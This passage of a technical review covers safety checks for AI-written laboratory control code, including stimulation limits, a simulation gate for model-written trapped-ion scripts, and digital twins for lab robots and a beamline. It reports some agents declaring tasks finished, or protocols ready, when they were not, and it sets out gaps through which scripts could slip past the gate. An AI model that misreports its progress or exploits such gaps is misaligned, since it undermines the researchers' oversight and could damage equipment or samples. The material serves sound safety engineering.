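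For two of the cortical networks, training accounted for the effects of neighbouring electrodes. These networks activated too many electrodes less often than the basic version, but both still produced some unsafe patterns. Downing and colleagues argue that a penalty can lower the average output without guaranteeing that every pattern stays within the limits. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* reports that, in the experiment with the blind participant, its methods achieved the desired brain activity with less current than conventional ones, but a lower average current does not rule out an occasional excess there either.

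A fixed maximum inside the network can provide that guarantee if someone sets it correctly. In the basic cortical network, the maximum charge was 21.76 nC, about 7 percent above the safety limit of 20.4 nC. When an electrode exceeded the limit, its charge was often at this maximum. Lowering the maximum to 20.4 nC would have prevented every charge violation without any fuzzing. A laboratory should compare its schema with its safety limits in the same way before it spends time on a search.

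### Clipping or rejecting an unsafe pulse

Clinical implants usually have another safeguard between the model and the tissue. The Argus II, a retinal implant that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2013, has an external processor that turns camera images into stimulation. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit*, this processor checks the total current and the maximum charge per phase before it sends settings to the implant. Clinicians can also write their own test scripts on a separate laptop, and the fitting software and the processor's firmware keep those scripts within the safety limits. A laboratory could enforce limits on scripts from a language model in the same way.

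The FDA's *Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) Guidance for Retinal Prostheses* (2013) recommends that manufacturers describe the limits on stimulation settings, the error logs, and any protection against programming mistakes by clinicians. It also recommends explaining how the maximum values of different settings will overlap on a single electrode, which concerns their joint limits. These recommendations are not binding.

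Firmware can respond to an unsafe pattern by clipping a value to its maximum, rescaling the whole pattern or dropping some pulses. Downing and colleagues point out that these responses protect the patient but hide whether the network behaved safely, which makes the network harder to improve. These responses also change the stimulus. To bring the 7.2 mA pattern down to 6 mA, firmware could reduce the current on all 90 electrodes from 80 to about 67 µA, but some currents might then be too weak to produce a visible spot. It could instead switch off 15 electrodes, but part of the image would disappear.

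In an experiment, a changed stimulus can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a researcher wants to compare responses to 10, 20, 30 and 40 µA, but the driver clips everything above 20 µA to 20 µA. The last three stimuli are then identical, and the researcher may conclude that the cells' response levels off at 20 µA.

Clipping handles unit errors especially badly. If a model writes 10 µA as 10,000 because it used nanoamps, a driver that clips at 20 µA will deliver twice the intended current. Any sufficiently large error produces the strongest stimulus the laboratory permits. A driver that rejects the file delivers nothing, and the error message shows the researcher what went wrong.

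Clipping can also unbalance a pulse. A first phase of 30 µA for 100 µs and an opposite phase of 10 µA for 300 µs each carry 3 nC. If the driver reduces the first current to 20 µA, that phase carries 2 nC, and every pulse leaves 1 nC behind. The driver would have to adjust both phases together or check the balance again after clipping.

In a loop like Hill's, the effects could persist into later runs. If the log contained the requested current instead of the delivered one, the next prompt would pair a good score with a stimulus the organoid never received. Nothing in the prompt would lead the model to stop requesting values above the limit, either.

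If a visual prosthesis rejected every unsafe pattern, its user could lose their sight in the middle of a street, with no time to correct the settings. Clipping or rescaling the pattern makes sense there, provided the device logs the original request, because a dimmer image is better than none. A laboratory that checks a protocol before an experiment can reject it and ask the model for another.

The choice is harder once an experiment is under way, because omitting a pulse can spoil a trial as much as weakening it. The control program could end the trial, mark it as incomplete and exclude it from the results. If the laboratory clips pulses instead, it should record the requested and delivered values and flag every trial in which they differ.

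### Adapting the method to language models

Downing and colleagues did not test a language model, and Hill reports no comparable test of the organoid loop. A test of a language model could use much the same constraints, with limits that suit the laboratory's electrodes, but it would need different inputs. The fuzzer would alter a prompt instead of rotating an image. It could reword the goal, switch from microamps to nanoamps or leave out the organoid's age. It could also change the record of earlier runs, for example by adding a long series of failures to see whether the model keeps raising the current.

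The fuzzer should check the model's output before any safeguard changes it. Constrained decoding, like clipping, can hide a mistake. Testing without the numeric limits would show how often the model's output exceeds them, and testing with them would show which unsafe combinations they still allow, such as the highest current and longest pulse in Hill's ranges.

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe. The fuzzer would have to run each important prompt several times, which takes longer than testing an image network. If each reply took ten seconds, 10,000 tests run one after another would take about 28 hours, although a laboratory could run many at once. The laboratory would also have to repeat the tests when it changed the model or the standard part of the prompt.

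A control script's commands can depend on what the cells do, so the fuzzer would have to run each script against a simulated device and vary the simulated spikes as well as the prompt. A script might be safe at ten spikes a second but exceed a limit at a hundred. Downing and colleagues expect their coverage measures to work for stimulation that changes over time, but say the method of altering inputs may need to change. The laboratory would also have to add limits on the number of pulses and the accumulated charge.

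The four constraints cannot detect a protocol that is permitted but wrong. Giving the model two prompts that mean the same thing and comparing the files can reveal some of these errors. A request for one pulse every 20 milliseconds should produce the same frequency as a request for 50 Hz. If one file lists the frequency as 50 and the other as 20, at least one is wrong, even though both values are safe. The comparison would miss an error that appeared in both files.

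A laboratory can also fuzz its validator without a language model. A short program can generate millions of random parameter files, and an independently written calculation can determine which ones are unsafe. Any disagreement between that calculation and the validator points to a fault in one of them. This would catch the sign error with negative currents and the Shannon equation with the wrong units.

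## A gate for model-written code on a trapped-ion experiment

A control script can calculate its settings while it runs, so the surest way to find out what it will do is to run it somewhere harmless first. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does this automatically for a physics laboratory at Duke University. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 writes scripts that control lasers, electrode voltages and radio-frequency drives. The gate runs each script in a simulator and compares every hardware operation with the laboratory's limits.

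The apparatus holds a calcium ion and a molecular ion in an electric field and uses short laser pulses to cool, excite and measure them. A script sets each pulse's channel, strength, duration and start time, much as it would for a current pulse from a stimulator.

### From script to hardware

Wang and colleagues designed the gate for an agent that makes mistakes, not one that tries to cause damage. Misleading text in a log or error message could also lead the agent to write a dangerous command, so the gate does not rely on the agent's cooperation.

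Suppose the operator asks for a Rabi measurement, in which laser pulses of different lengths drive the ion back and forth between two states. The script goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits the script as a tool call. Its connection leads only to the gate, so it cannot contact the control system directly.
2. Software breaks the code down into its function calls and imports. It rejects the script if any of them is on a list of forbidden ones, such as commands that act on the host computer.
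3. A separate computer executes the script in the simulator, which records every hardware operation. The record, or trace, includes each laser's frequency, amplitude and phase, each output voltage and each switching pulse.
4. Software compares every value in the trace with the bounds for that particular device. A single value outside them blocks the whole script.
5. If everything passes, the gate issues a token, a digital permit that covers only this call with these exact contents.
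6. The gate uses up the token and forwards the call. The hardware runs the script, and the agent receives the data and logs.

The token ensures that the script that runs is the one that passed. Without it, an agent could get approval for one version, correct a line and run the new version unchecked. Wang and colleagues' gate requires a separate dry run for the corrected script. Each token works only once, even if two calls try to use it simultaneously. The gate also stores a fingerprint of each script that passes, so an agent that resubmits exactly the same text gets a new token without another simulation.

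The gate does not use a language model to reach its verdict, so an argument in the script's comments cannot affect it. The same trace and bounds always produce the same verdict.

The laboratory uses ARTIQ, an open-source control system for quantum physics experiments, and a simulator that Riesebos and Brown (2022) describe in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software*. The simulator replaces each device driver with a simulated one that accepts the same commands. When the script changes a setting, the simulated driver stores the new value and the time of the change. The simulator does not wait through the script's delays, so in tests with software from two ion-trap systems it ran 6.9 times faster than the hardware on average.

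### Blocked calls and withheld devices

If the gate cannot reach a verdict, for example because the simulator's computer is offline, it blocks the call and refers it to a person, who can issue a token by hand. Wang and colleagues also require human approval for some operations, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage. For instance, switching off the trap's radio-frequency drive releases all the ions, and the laboratory has to load new ones.

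A human-issued token can allow a set number of repeated runs and stays valid across sessions until someone revokes it. This saves the operator from approving each run separately, but the approval can outlast the conditions that justified it. In a stimulation laboratory, a token issued on Monday for 50 runs could still have 20 left on Friday, when the cells might be in worse condition.

The gate records every call and decision in an audit log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. After a fault, researchers can reconstruct which scripts ran, in what order and on whose authority. If a laboratory also stored the traces, it could calculate how much stimulation a culture should have received before it deteriorated.

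Two dangerous devices are off limits to the agent. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. It appears in the trace, but the configuration denies access to it, so any script that operates it fails the review. The other is the oven that supplies atoms for the trap. It runs from a separate power supply over a serial cable, never appears in a trace, and has no interface that the agent can use. The oven is therefore protected even if the configuration is wrong, but that could change if someone later connected its power supply to a computer the agent can reach.

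A laboratory can withhold equipment from the agent only if the agent doesn't need it. An organoid experiment cannot run without its current source, so the laboratory has to limit the source instead.

The simulator does not model some instruments that are useful to the agent. For one such instrument, a waveform generator, Wang and colleagues require a token issued by a person, which helps only if that person reviews the request carefully.

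*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) describes a similar gate that also rejects a new hardware job while another is queued or running. Stimulation laboratories could use the same rule, because two protocols that each stay within a total-current limit might exceed it together. The agent in that system can write new measurement sequences, which go through the same checks, but a person has to approve any change to the control code or drivers.

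### A voltage that climbs in a loop

The advantage of a dry run is easiest to see when a script builds up a value gradually. The following simplified script raises the voltage on an electrode and sends a laser pulse at each setting. Suppose the electrode's limit is 10 volts.

```python
voltage = 1.0
for step in range(20):
    electrode.set(voltage)
    laser.pulse(5*us)
    voltage += 0.5
```

The only voltages in the code are 1.0 and 0.5, so a search for numbers above the limit finds nothing wrong. A person might multiply 20 steps by 0.5 volts, get exactly 10 and approve the script, forgetting that it starts at 1 volt. The dry run records the actual settings:

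| Pass through the loop | Voltage in the trace | Result |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1.0 V | within the limit |
| 2 | 1.5 V | within the limit |
| 19 | 10.0 V | at the limit |
| 20 | 10.5 V | blocks the script |

The gate blocks the script before the first pulse. A limit in the driver would let the script run until the 20th pass and then stop it, possibly leaving 10 volts on the electrode. Wang and colleagues report that their gate caught excessive values that built up over loops, were expressed in a device's internal units, or were inside recorded pulse sequences.

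However, checking operations one at a time does not limit how many can run. M-Labs' *Getting started with the core device*, part of the ARTIQ manual, includes a loop that sends a million pulses, each 2 µs long and 2 µs apart. Every pulse would pass a 5 µs limit, and the loop would finish in four seconds. The trace of such a loop contains the data needed to count the pulses on each electrode and add up their charge, but somebody has to write that check.

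Charge balance also involves more than one operation. *Charge-Balanced Control of Linear Systems* (2026) treats it as a constraint that links inputs at different times. In a trace, the two phases of a pulse can appear as separate operations, each within its own bounds. A checker therefore has to group the operations into stimulation cycles before testing whether the charges cancel.

Another example in the ARTIQ manual records 50 pulses and replays them forever. A dry run of that script would never finish, so a gate needs a time limit and should block any script that reaches it.

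### What the agent achieved and where it needed advice

Wang and colleagues gave the agent five calibration tasks, each with a short prompt and the relevant facts about the hardware. The agent wrote the code, ran it through the gate and revised it based on the measurements.

| Task | Result | Operator's advice |
|--|--|--|
| Slow the ions with laser light | good enough for the later tasks | none |
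| Find the frequency of a transition in the ion | found and fitted the line | none |
| Remove most of the remaining vibration | an average of 0.20 and 0.45 quanta left in two modes | take more data, judge results by the quality of the fit, shorten the sequence |
| Drive the ion between two states | half a cycle in 4.97 µs | none |
| Measure how long the ion keeps its quantum state | 904 µs | none |

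When asked for a shorter sequence, the agent changed its cooling method, which reduced the duration from about 80 to 19 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues have not yet systematically compared these calibrations with the laboratory's hand-written code.

The agent needed much more help with a sixth task, cancelling magnetic noise from the 60 Hz power supply. It measured the noise through the ion, calculated an opposing waveform and sent it to the external waveform generator. Without compensation, the ion's signal first collapsed after about 180 µs. With compensation, the signal decayed over about 1,480 µs, roughly the same as when the laboratory synchronised each measurement with the power line.

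The operator had to choose a better measure of success, correct how the agent represented the waveform's phase, and point out fits that would have overstated the improvement. The agent kept adjusting two settings after this had stopped helping, and repeatedly declared that it had finished. Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the underlying physics questions separately, and it answered them correctly. They suspect that the long record of earlier attempts kept the agent on the same approach, although they base this on a single campaign.

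These mistakes were scientific and broke no hardware limit, so the gate could not have caught them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the gate obstructs normal work by giving it 631 realistic calibration scripts, and it approved all of them. By the usual statistical standards, the true false-rejection rate for scripts of this kind could still be as high as about 0.5 percent. They also attacked the gate with 1,932 scripts. It blocked every direct attempt to exceed a declared limit, but some other scripts passed, partly because of gaps that remain open.

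The legitimate scripts were calibrations whose operations did not depend on measurements taken during the run. In a laboratory where organoids play games, many legitimate scripts depend on such measurements, so the same gate would wrongly reject far more scripts.

### What remains the operator's responsibility

The operator writes the bounds, and the gate enforces them even when they are wrong. The operator also has to supply any joint limit, such as the combined power of several channels that feed one laser beam.

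Reviewing each script separately causes a problem for stimulation because the dose adds up across scripts. Wang and colleagues regard a setting left over from an earlier script as safe because the earlier review covered it, which works for a voltage but not for a dose. A script with 200 pulses per electrode could pass once and then run thousands of times without another simulation. A stimulation laboratory would need to keep a running total of the dose each culture receives across all scripts.

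The paper is inconsistent about devices that the operator has not declared. According to its description of the review, the gate blocks a script that uses one and refers it to a person, but according to its list of limits, undeclared channels pass without a check. A laboratory that adopts the software should test this by submitting a script that switches an undeclared, disconnected channel. If the script passes, the operator should declare every channel and mark the unused ones as denied.

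An approval can also remain in force after the operator tightens the limits it was based on. Suppose a script that uses 8 µA passes when the limit is 10 µA. The operator then lowers the limit to 5 µA, and the agent resubmits the script. The gate matches the text to the stored approval and issues a token, unless the operator has cancelled that approval by hand. Wang and colleagues chose not to re-simulate every script after each change in limits because this would take too long during routine tuning. Storing the trace with the approval would be faster. The recorded values don't depend on the limits, so software could check them against the new ones without another simulation.

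The simulator is imperfect too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reproduce every advanced feature of the device drivers, so the hardware may do something that the trace does not show. Riesebos and Brown found that the simulator's predictions of an experiment's total length were off by an average of 2.1 percent when they used the better of two configurations for each type of experiment. Most of this error should be harmless, because it comes largely from pauses whose exact length doesn't matter. But some simulated drivers take less time than the real ones. If one of these drivers ran between the commands that start and stop a current, the real pulse would be longer than the one that passed the check.

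A missed deadline could have worse consequences. M-Labs' *ARTIQ Real-Time I/O concepts* describes a 2 µs pulse as two scheduled events, one that switches the output on and one that switches it off. ARTIQ raises an error if the processor submits an event too late, but the simulator cannot reliably predict when that will happen. If only the second event were late, the output could stay on.

Even a perfect simulator of the hardware would not show whether an experiment makes sense, because the trace records when a laser fires and how strongly, but not what the light does to the ion. A script can therefore stay within every bound and still run a meaningless sequence. Wang and colleagues expect the agent to notice such errors in its results. Hill's loop could instead reward them, since a stimulation artefact can raise the score.

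### Why a dry run cannot cover every branch

A dry run predicts the real run only if both follow the same path through the code. A script that branches on a measurement may take a different path each time. A dry run has no ion to measure, so the simulated light detector always reports zero photons, and the trace covers only the branch for a dark ion.

The equivalent for neurons would be a simulated culture that never fires. The CL1 script that sends a pulse after each spike would then produce a trace with no pulses and stay within every limit, but with living neurons it might stimulate hundreds of times a second.

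Riesebos and Brown's simulator lets a tester set the input values in advance, so a laboratory could repeat the dry run with different measurements. But the number of paths doubles with every measurement that has two possible outcomes. For *n* such measurements, there are 2ⁿ paths:

| Measurements | Possible paths | Time at one dry run per second |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
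| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 34 years |

One trial of Hill's game has up to 15 steps. If each step can go left or right, a trial has up to 32,768 possible paths, and a block of ten trials has up to 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. The CL1 loop can check for spikes 25,000 times in one second, so the number of possible paths in that second has more than 7,500 digits.

Some loops do not have a fixed number of measurements. For example, a script might repeat a pulse until the cells respond, and it would run forever if they never did. No method can determine in general whether such a loop will end.

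Counting paths can overstate how hard a script is to check. Within one trial of Hill's game, the next action depends mainly on the predator's position and the step number. Eight positions and 15 steps give only 120 combinations, so a checker could examine those instead of whole paths. This works less well for a script that keeps more information, such as one that adjusts the current based on a running average of neural activity.

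Wang and colleagues limit automatic approval to scripts whose operations do not depend on measurements. The code screening rejects scripts in which it detects a branch that depends on a measurement, but it cannot detect every form such a branch could take. The agent can still adapt between runs by reading the results and writing a new script for the gate to check.

Hill's outer loop, which selects new settings after each run, would fit this arrangement, but the game would not, because the script has to respond to the organoid at every step. A laboratory could make each step a separate script, but every response to the organoid would then have to wait for a dry run.

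### Limits that act during stimulation

A limit in the driver applies whichever branch the script takes, so one calculation covers every branch, provided the script cannot bypass the driver or reset its counter. If the driver allows at most 3 nC per phase and ten pulses a second on each electrode, no script can deliver more than 36,000 pulses to an electrode in an hour, or 108 microcoulombs in each direction.

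Medical devices that respond to brain activity already use such limits. The RNS System, an epilepsy implant, gives at most five consecutive treatments for each event it detects, according to *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025). A detector stuck on one event therefore could not cause endless stimulation. A laboratory that copied this rule would also need a daily maximum, in case a faulty detector kept reporting new events.

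In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, the device changes the amplitude as the patient walks, but only between 50% and 100% of the value clinicians had already chosen for that patient. The frequency, pulse width and electrode contact stay fixed. A wrong reading can weaken the treatment, but it cannot raise the amplitude above a level that clinicians have tested.

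Wrong readings do occur. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, lists faulty adaptation due to artefacts among the difficulties of programming these devices. A limit on amplitude would restrict how strongly the system could respond to artefacts, though it would not remove them.

A run-time limit can also become stricter when something goes wrong. *A translational platform for prototyping closed-loop neuromodulation systems* describes a stimulator that monitors for after-discharges, bursts of abnormal activity that continue after a stimulus. If it detects one, it stops stimulating, lowers the amplitude and sets a new ceiling for later pulses. It raises the amplitude in steps of 0.05 volts, which gives the detector time to respond, and lowers it in steps of 0.1 volts. For an organoid, the warning sign might be a sudden change in firing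 rate or a rise in electrode impedance.

Physics laboratories with language-model agents have built similar limits into their instruments. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, report more than 850 tasks over 90 days. Their agent can turn the mirrors that steer the laser beams, but the mirrors' control program limits each step to 2 volts, and the system reads each setting back afterwards. If a required check fails, the agent stops and asks a person. Ten steps in the same direction could still add up to 20 volts, so a stimulator would also need an absolute maximum.

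Reading the output back can reveal faults that no dry run would. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (Rha, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues, 2026) describes a measurement in which the signal exceeded an amplifier's range. The control software discarded the data, switched off the current source and reported the fault. The agent proposed a wider input range, and separate software checked the new settings before the next attempt.

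A stimulator could respond in the same way when it reaches its voltage limit partway through a pulse, as in Plexon's example. If it detected the lost current, it could discharge the electrode, stop the train and report that the pulse had failed. A hardware timer could switch off any output that stayed on longer than the maximum phase duration.

A run-time limit should block whole pulses, never parts of them, and record each blocked pulse. In a game that rewards neural activity, the most active cultures would reach the limit most often, so excluding every affected trial would bias the results towards quiet cultures. Before the experiment, the laboratory could run the script with a range of simulated firing rates to see how often normal activity would reach the limit. If this happened too often, the laboratory could redesign the reward.

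## Running the protocol in simulation first: liquid handling, a beamline and virtual patients

The gate on the trapped-ion experiment simulates a script to show which commands the hardware would receive. A simulation can also predict the effects of those commands, as far as someone has modelled them. Engineers call such a model a digital twin when it represents particular equipment and accepts the same commands. A twin at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States predicts whether laboratory robots will collide, and one at Brookhaven National Laboratory tracks the state of an X-ray instrument. A simulation of the human brain addresses the harder question of whether stimulation would help.

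### From a sentence to a simulated collision

*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the Argonne system, which turns a request in English into instructions for a bench of robots. A pipetting robot called the OT-2 mixes liquids in a plate of small wells. A robot arm then carries the plate between a sealer, a thermocycler that heats and cools it, a peeler that removes the seal and a plate reader that measures fluorescence.

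The main test was PCR, a method of copying DNA. The published example runs as follows:

1. Language-model agents plan the experiment. One looks up the reagent maker's instructions, another turns them into numbered steps, and others criticise and correct the result. One step puts 5 microlitres of DNA into wells B2 and G2. Two control wells get water instead.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converts the plan into a Python script for the OT-2 and a structured text file that lists the actions of every machine in order.
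3. The laboratory's control software checks that the file has the required fields, that each machine exists and that it can perform the requested action.
4. The same control software runs the file on the digital twin. At step 6, the arm pushes the plate into the thermocycler while the lid is closed.
5. The run stops. The model receives the number of the failed step, the message "Collision between microplate and bio_biometra3_96" and a request to rewrite the file.
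6. The corrected file goes back to the twin, and the cycle repeats until no fault appears.

Sonnet's file placed the command to open the lid after the transfer, although the prompt required the lid to be open before a plate goes in. A schema check would not find this mistake, because every action is valid and only the order is wrong.

Five of the six models Hsu and colleagues tested made the same mistake with both the thermocycler and the plate reader. The table gives the accuracy of each model's first file as an F1 score, which is 2 × correct steps ÷ (2 × correct steps + missing steps + extra steps).

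| Model | F1 score of first file | Simulated runs until no fault appeared |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 3, but a necessary step was missing |

After a message about one lid, Opus and Gemini Pro corrected both lids. Sonnet and Gemini Flash corrected only the lid in the message, and their protocols then collided with the other. Flash-Lite's final file left out the peeling step, so the plate reader would have measured through the seal. The twin passed the file because leaving the seal on causes no collision, and a researcher had to point out the omission.

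To test whether a model could find such faults without the twin, Hsu and colleagues gave Sonnet a plan that put two plates in the plate reader at once. When asked to review its work, Sonnet identified the conflict and moved one plate to a temporary station. A second review identified that this plate now blocked the station, and Sonnet moved it again. Sonnet then reported that the protocol was ready, although the arm would still have hit closed lids and some plates were in the wrong orientation. The test covered only one model and one task, but it suggests that a model's review of its own protocol is a poor substitute for a physical simulation.

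The published prompt may encourage the orientation mistake. Its rules forbid moving a plate directly between a "wide" and a "narrow" position, but its sample file includes such a move.

The planning results are harder to interpret. The reference for the PCR task was a plan that GPT-5 wrote and a biologist approved, so GPT-5 was bound to score 1.0 on that task. Hsu and colleagues conclude that dividing the planning among several agents works better than using one model, but their figures are mixed. With a detailed prompt, the other four models scored 0.80 to 0.91 alone and 0.67 to 0.80 as a team. With an open-ended prompt, the Claude models did better as a team and the Gemini models did better alone.

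Hsu and colleagues also ran a PCR protocol on the real bench. The wells with DNA fluoresced strongly and the controls did not, similar to the results when a scientist did the work by hand. They ran a second protocol, for staining cells, only in simulation. All six models produced a machine file that passed the first time. These passes are weak evidence because the protocol is difficult mainly in its pipetting, which the twin does not model.

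### What the twin leaves out of a chemical delivery

The twin checks whether a plate is present, whether the arm can reach it and whether anything collides. It does not simulate liquids, chemical reactions or living cells, which are most of what a laboratory that stimulates neurons with dopamine would need to check.

Concentration is the simplest example. Suppose a laboratory wants 1 millimolar caged dopamine, as in the experiment by Jordan and colleagues, and has a 100 millimolar stock solution. Adding 10 microlitres of stock to 990 microlitres of medium gives the right concentration. If the model writes 100 microlitres of stock instead of 10, the concentration is about 9 millimolar. The arm carries the plate along the same path in both cases, so the twin passes both protocols.

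The volume that reaches the well can also differ from the volume in the script, for example if the pipette draws in an air bubble. Even if the delivery is perfect, the laboratory can't tell from it how the cells will respond. Hsu and colleagues therefore have a researcher review every protocol after the simulation, partly because a model may make the experiment scientifically unsound when it changes the protocol to fix a collision.

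### Checking the pipetting script against assay rules

Part of the same team has built a system for the OT-2 that covers some of this gap. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) checks the script before the run and uses a camera to monitor the pipette during it.

In the first check, a language model receives the Python script and 22 rules about particular types of experiment. One rule requires changing the pipette tip between handling a DNA sample and a control well that should contain no DNA. A script that reuses the tip runs without an error, but the control may test positive for DNA.

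Setty and colleagues tested this on 24 scripts. They planted one error in each of 13 and took the other 11 from the manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library. Two of the tutorial scripts turned out to reuse tips wrongly, so the final set had nine correct scripts and 15 faulty ones.

Simple pattern matching with the rules, without a language model, missed five of the faulty scripts. Catching four of these errors required following the logic of the code, such as a loop that reuses a tip by default. All five language models caught all 13 planted errors with or without the rules. The rules mainly reduced false alarms. The models wrongly flagged one to three of the nine sound scripts with the rules and three to eight without them. An open-weight model did as well as the best commercial ones, though it took about a minute per script.

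Each planted error broke a rule in the database, so the test does not measure how well the system handles a mistake that nobody wrote a rule for. A stimulation laboratory would have to write its own rules. One rule could forbid a script from counting spikes on an electrode it also stimulates, the fault in Hill's game. A language model could check for this even when the script calculates the electrode numbers, although its result would be less certain than that of a test in code.

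The camera addresses the question of actual volume. Software compares four images of the pipette tip with images from normal transfers and sends unusual cases to a vision model, which decides whether to pause the robot. In a stricter mode, the vision model examines every transfer after the first six, which serve for calibration. Setty and colleagues planted each failure five times per liquid:

| Failure | Liquid | Caught in normal mode | Caught in stricter mode |
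|--|--|--|--|
| Pipette releases only part of the liquid | red or yellow dye | 3 of 5 for each dye | 5 of 5 for each dye |
| Pipette releases only part of the liquid | water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pipette draws up nothing | red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Pipette has no tip | red dye | 5 of 5 | not tested |

A clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side, and a dopamine solution would usually look like water. The system also does worse with small volumes. In tests on recorded images, it caught 64 percent of failures with a large pipette but only 31 percent with a 20-microlitre one, which the PCR example uses for every transfer. Even with the large pipette, the system caught only one in six air bubbles.

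The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed transfer. This is soon enough to protect later wells in some protocols, but it would not protect a culture that had already received the wrong dose.

### Comparing what two scripts do at a beamline

A collision is always a fault, but software needs a reference to check whether a script does what the experimenter asked. In *EnvTrace*, van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025) at Brookhaven compare the script with one that people have already checked.

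Their instrument is a beamline, a station where an intense X-ray beam from a synchrotron hits a sample. Motors position the sample, a stage heats it and a detector records the scattered X-rays. The digital twin accepts the same commands as the real beamline and remembers the position of each motor, so a second movement starts where the first one ended. The comparison has four steps:

1. The twin runs both scripts and records a trace of each, with the time of every change.
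2. Software aligns the two traces. The match rate is the number of identical changes divided by the length of the aligned list, including any missing or extra changes.
3. A timing score compares the pace and duration of the changes that match.
4. If the script heats the sample, a temperature score compares the two temperature curves.

The score runs from 0 to 1. For a script without heating, it is:

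score = 0.8 × match rate + 0.2 × timing score

With heating, the weights are 0.6 for the match rate and 0.2 each for timing and temperature.

One request shows why van der Vleuten and colleagues compare traces instead of text. It asks for a grid of measurements, with *x* from 0 to 0.3 millimetres in steps of 0.15 and *y* from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.2. The reference script, simplified here, moves to each position in turn:

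```python
for x in (0, 0.15, 0.3):
    for y in (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6):
        sam.xabs(x)
        sam.yabs(y)
        sam.measure(1)
```

A model called Athene-v2 wrote the same script with `xr` and `yr` in place of `xabs` and `yabs`. About 95 percent of the characters are identical, but `xr` moves the sample by a given distance instead of to a given position, so the movements add up. GPT-5 wrote an entirely different script that scans the grid in a zigzag, which saves time.

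| | Reference | GPT-5 | Athene-v2 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Text | | very different | two command names differ |
| Number of measurements | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Final position (*x*, *y*) from a start at zero | 0.3, 0.6 mm | 0, 0.6 mm | 1.8, 3.6 mm |
| Covers the right grid | yes | yes | no |
| Score | | 0.654 | 0.531 |

Text similarity would favour the wrong script, and a simple unit test could mislead too. A test that counted the measurements would pass all three scripts, including the wrong one. The correct zigzag would fail a test that compared its final position with the reference's. The trace shows every position, so a person can see what each script did.

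The score is less convincing here. GPT-5's script is correct but scores only 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.871 = 0.654 because it visits the right positions in a different order. Van der Vleuten and colleagues treat scores below 0.6 as almost certain failures and those above 0.9 as reliable, so this correct script falls in the uncertain range between them, not far above a wrong one.

GPT-5's script also has a weakness that the score does not measure. It uses only relative movements and never goes to zero first, so it covers the right grid only if the sample starts at zero. A twin that always starts from zero would hide this problem. For real experiments, the Brookhaven software can load the instrument's latest positions into the twin, which would reveal it. A stimulation simulator could hide a similar problem if it starts with no leftover parameters when the real controller still holds some.

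Text similarity was a poor guide to behaviour across 20 tasks with loops or conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Athene-v2 both scored 57.2 percent on a standard measure of code similarity, but their average trace scores were 88.1 and 58.1 percent. The best model's trace score was 90.7 percent. Two beamline scientists scored 93.5 and 84.6 percent after debugging their code in the simulator. They lost points mostly because they had interpreted ambiguous requests differently from the reference.

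### Why a high trace score is not a safety check

An average score can hide a serious error in a single command. Suppose a reference script delivers 40 pulses of 2 µA, and a model's script delivers 39 of them correctly and one at 20 µA. If the trace contains one entry per pulse and the timing is perfect, the match rate is 39/40 and the score is 0.98. A laboratory that accepted everything above 0.9 would run the model's script. The laboratory should first check every value in the trace against its limits, and use the score only to find differences in what the script does.

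Van der Vleuten and colleagues also report a strict pass-or-fail version, which requires the same changes in the same order with similar timing. It would reject the script with the 20 µA pulse, but also many harmless scripts. In about one in ten simple tasks, even the reference script failed when compared with itself, because the simulator's timing varies slightly between runs.

Both versions need a known good script as a reference. They suit a laboratory that is choosing between models or testing a new prompt, because it can collect old protocols that already have such scripts. A new experiment has none, so someone has to read the trace and judge whether it matches the request.

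The twin also leaves out the physics of the experiment. It does not produce detector images or model exactly how a sample heats up. A script can therefore match the reference perfectly and still measure nothing, for example because the sample has slipped out of the beam.

### Proposals for brain stimulation in virtual patients

A protocol can do exactly what the experimenter asked and still have no benefit. *Literature-Guided Minimax Optimization of Virtual Epilepsy Neurostimulation* (Liu, 2026) used simulated patients to test whether a language model could propose helpful stimulation. The simulator, The Virtual Brain, divides the brain into 76 connected regions and uses equations for each region to model how seizures start and stop.

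The language model drew on 136 papers about epilepsy and brain stimulation. It proposed a region and a strength of stimulation, received the simulated result and tried again, for eight tests in total. Its best proposal was weak stimulation (strength 0.6) of the right hippocampus.

Liu scored each proposal by how much the simulated activity fluctuated over time, averaged over all regions and negated so that calmer activity scored higher. Liu tested each proposal on five virtual patients and gave it the score of the patient who did worst. This "minimax" rule is meant to avoid protocols that help most patients but harm one.

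To see how good the proposal was, Liu then tested every region at ten strengths, or 760 candidates in all. The proposal came fourth.

| Candidate | Score of the worst patient |
|--|--|
| Best of the 760: a left prefrontal region, strength 3.0 | −0.4351 |
| Language model's proposal: right hippocampus, strength 0.6 | −0.4433 |
| Typical best result from eight random candidates | −0.4735 |
| A right prefrontal region, strength 0 | −0.4787 |
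| Right hippocampus, strength 0 | −0.4968 |

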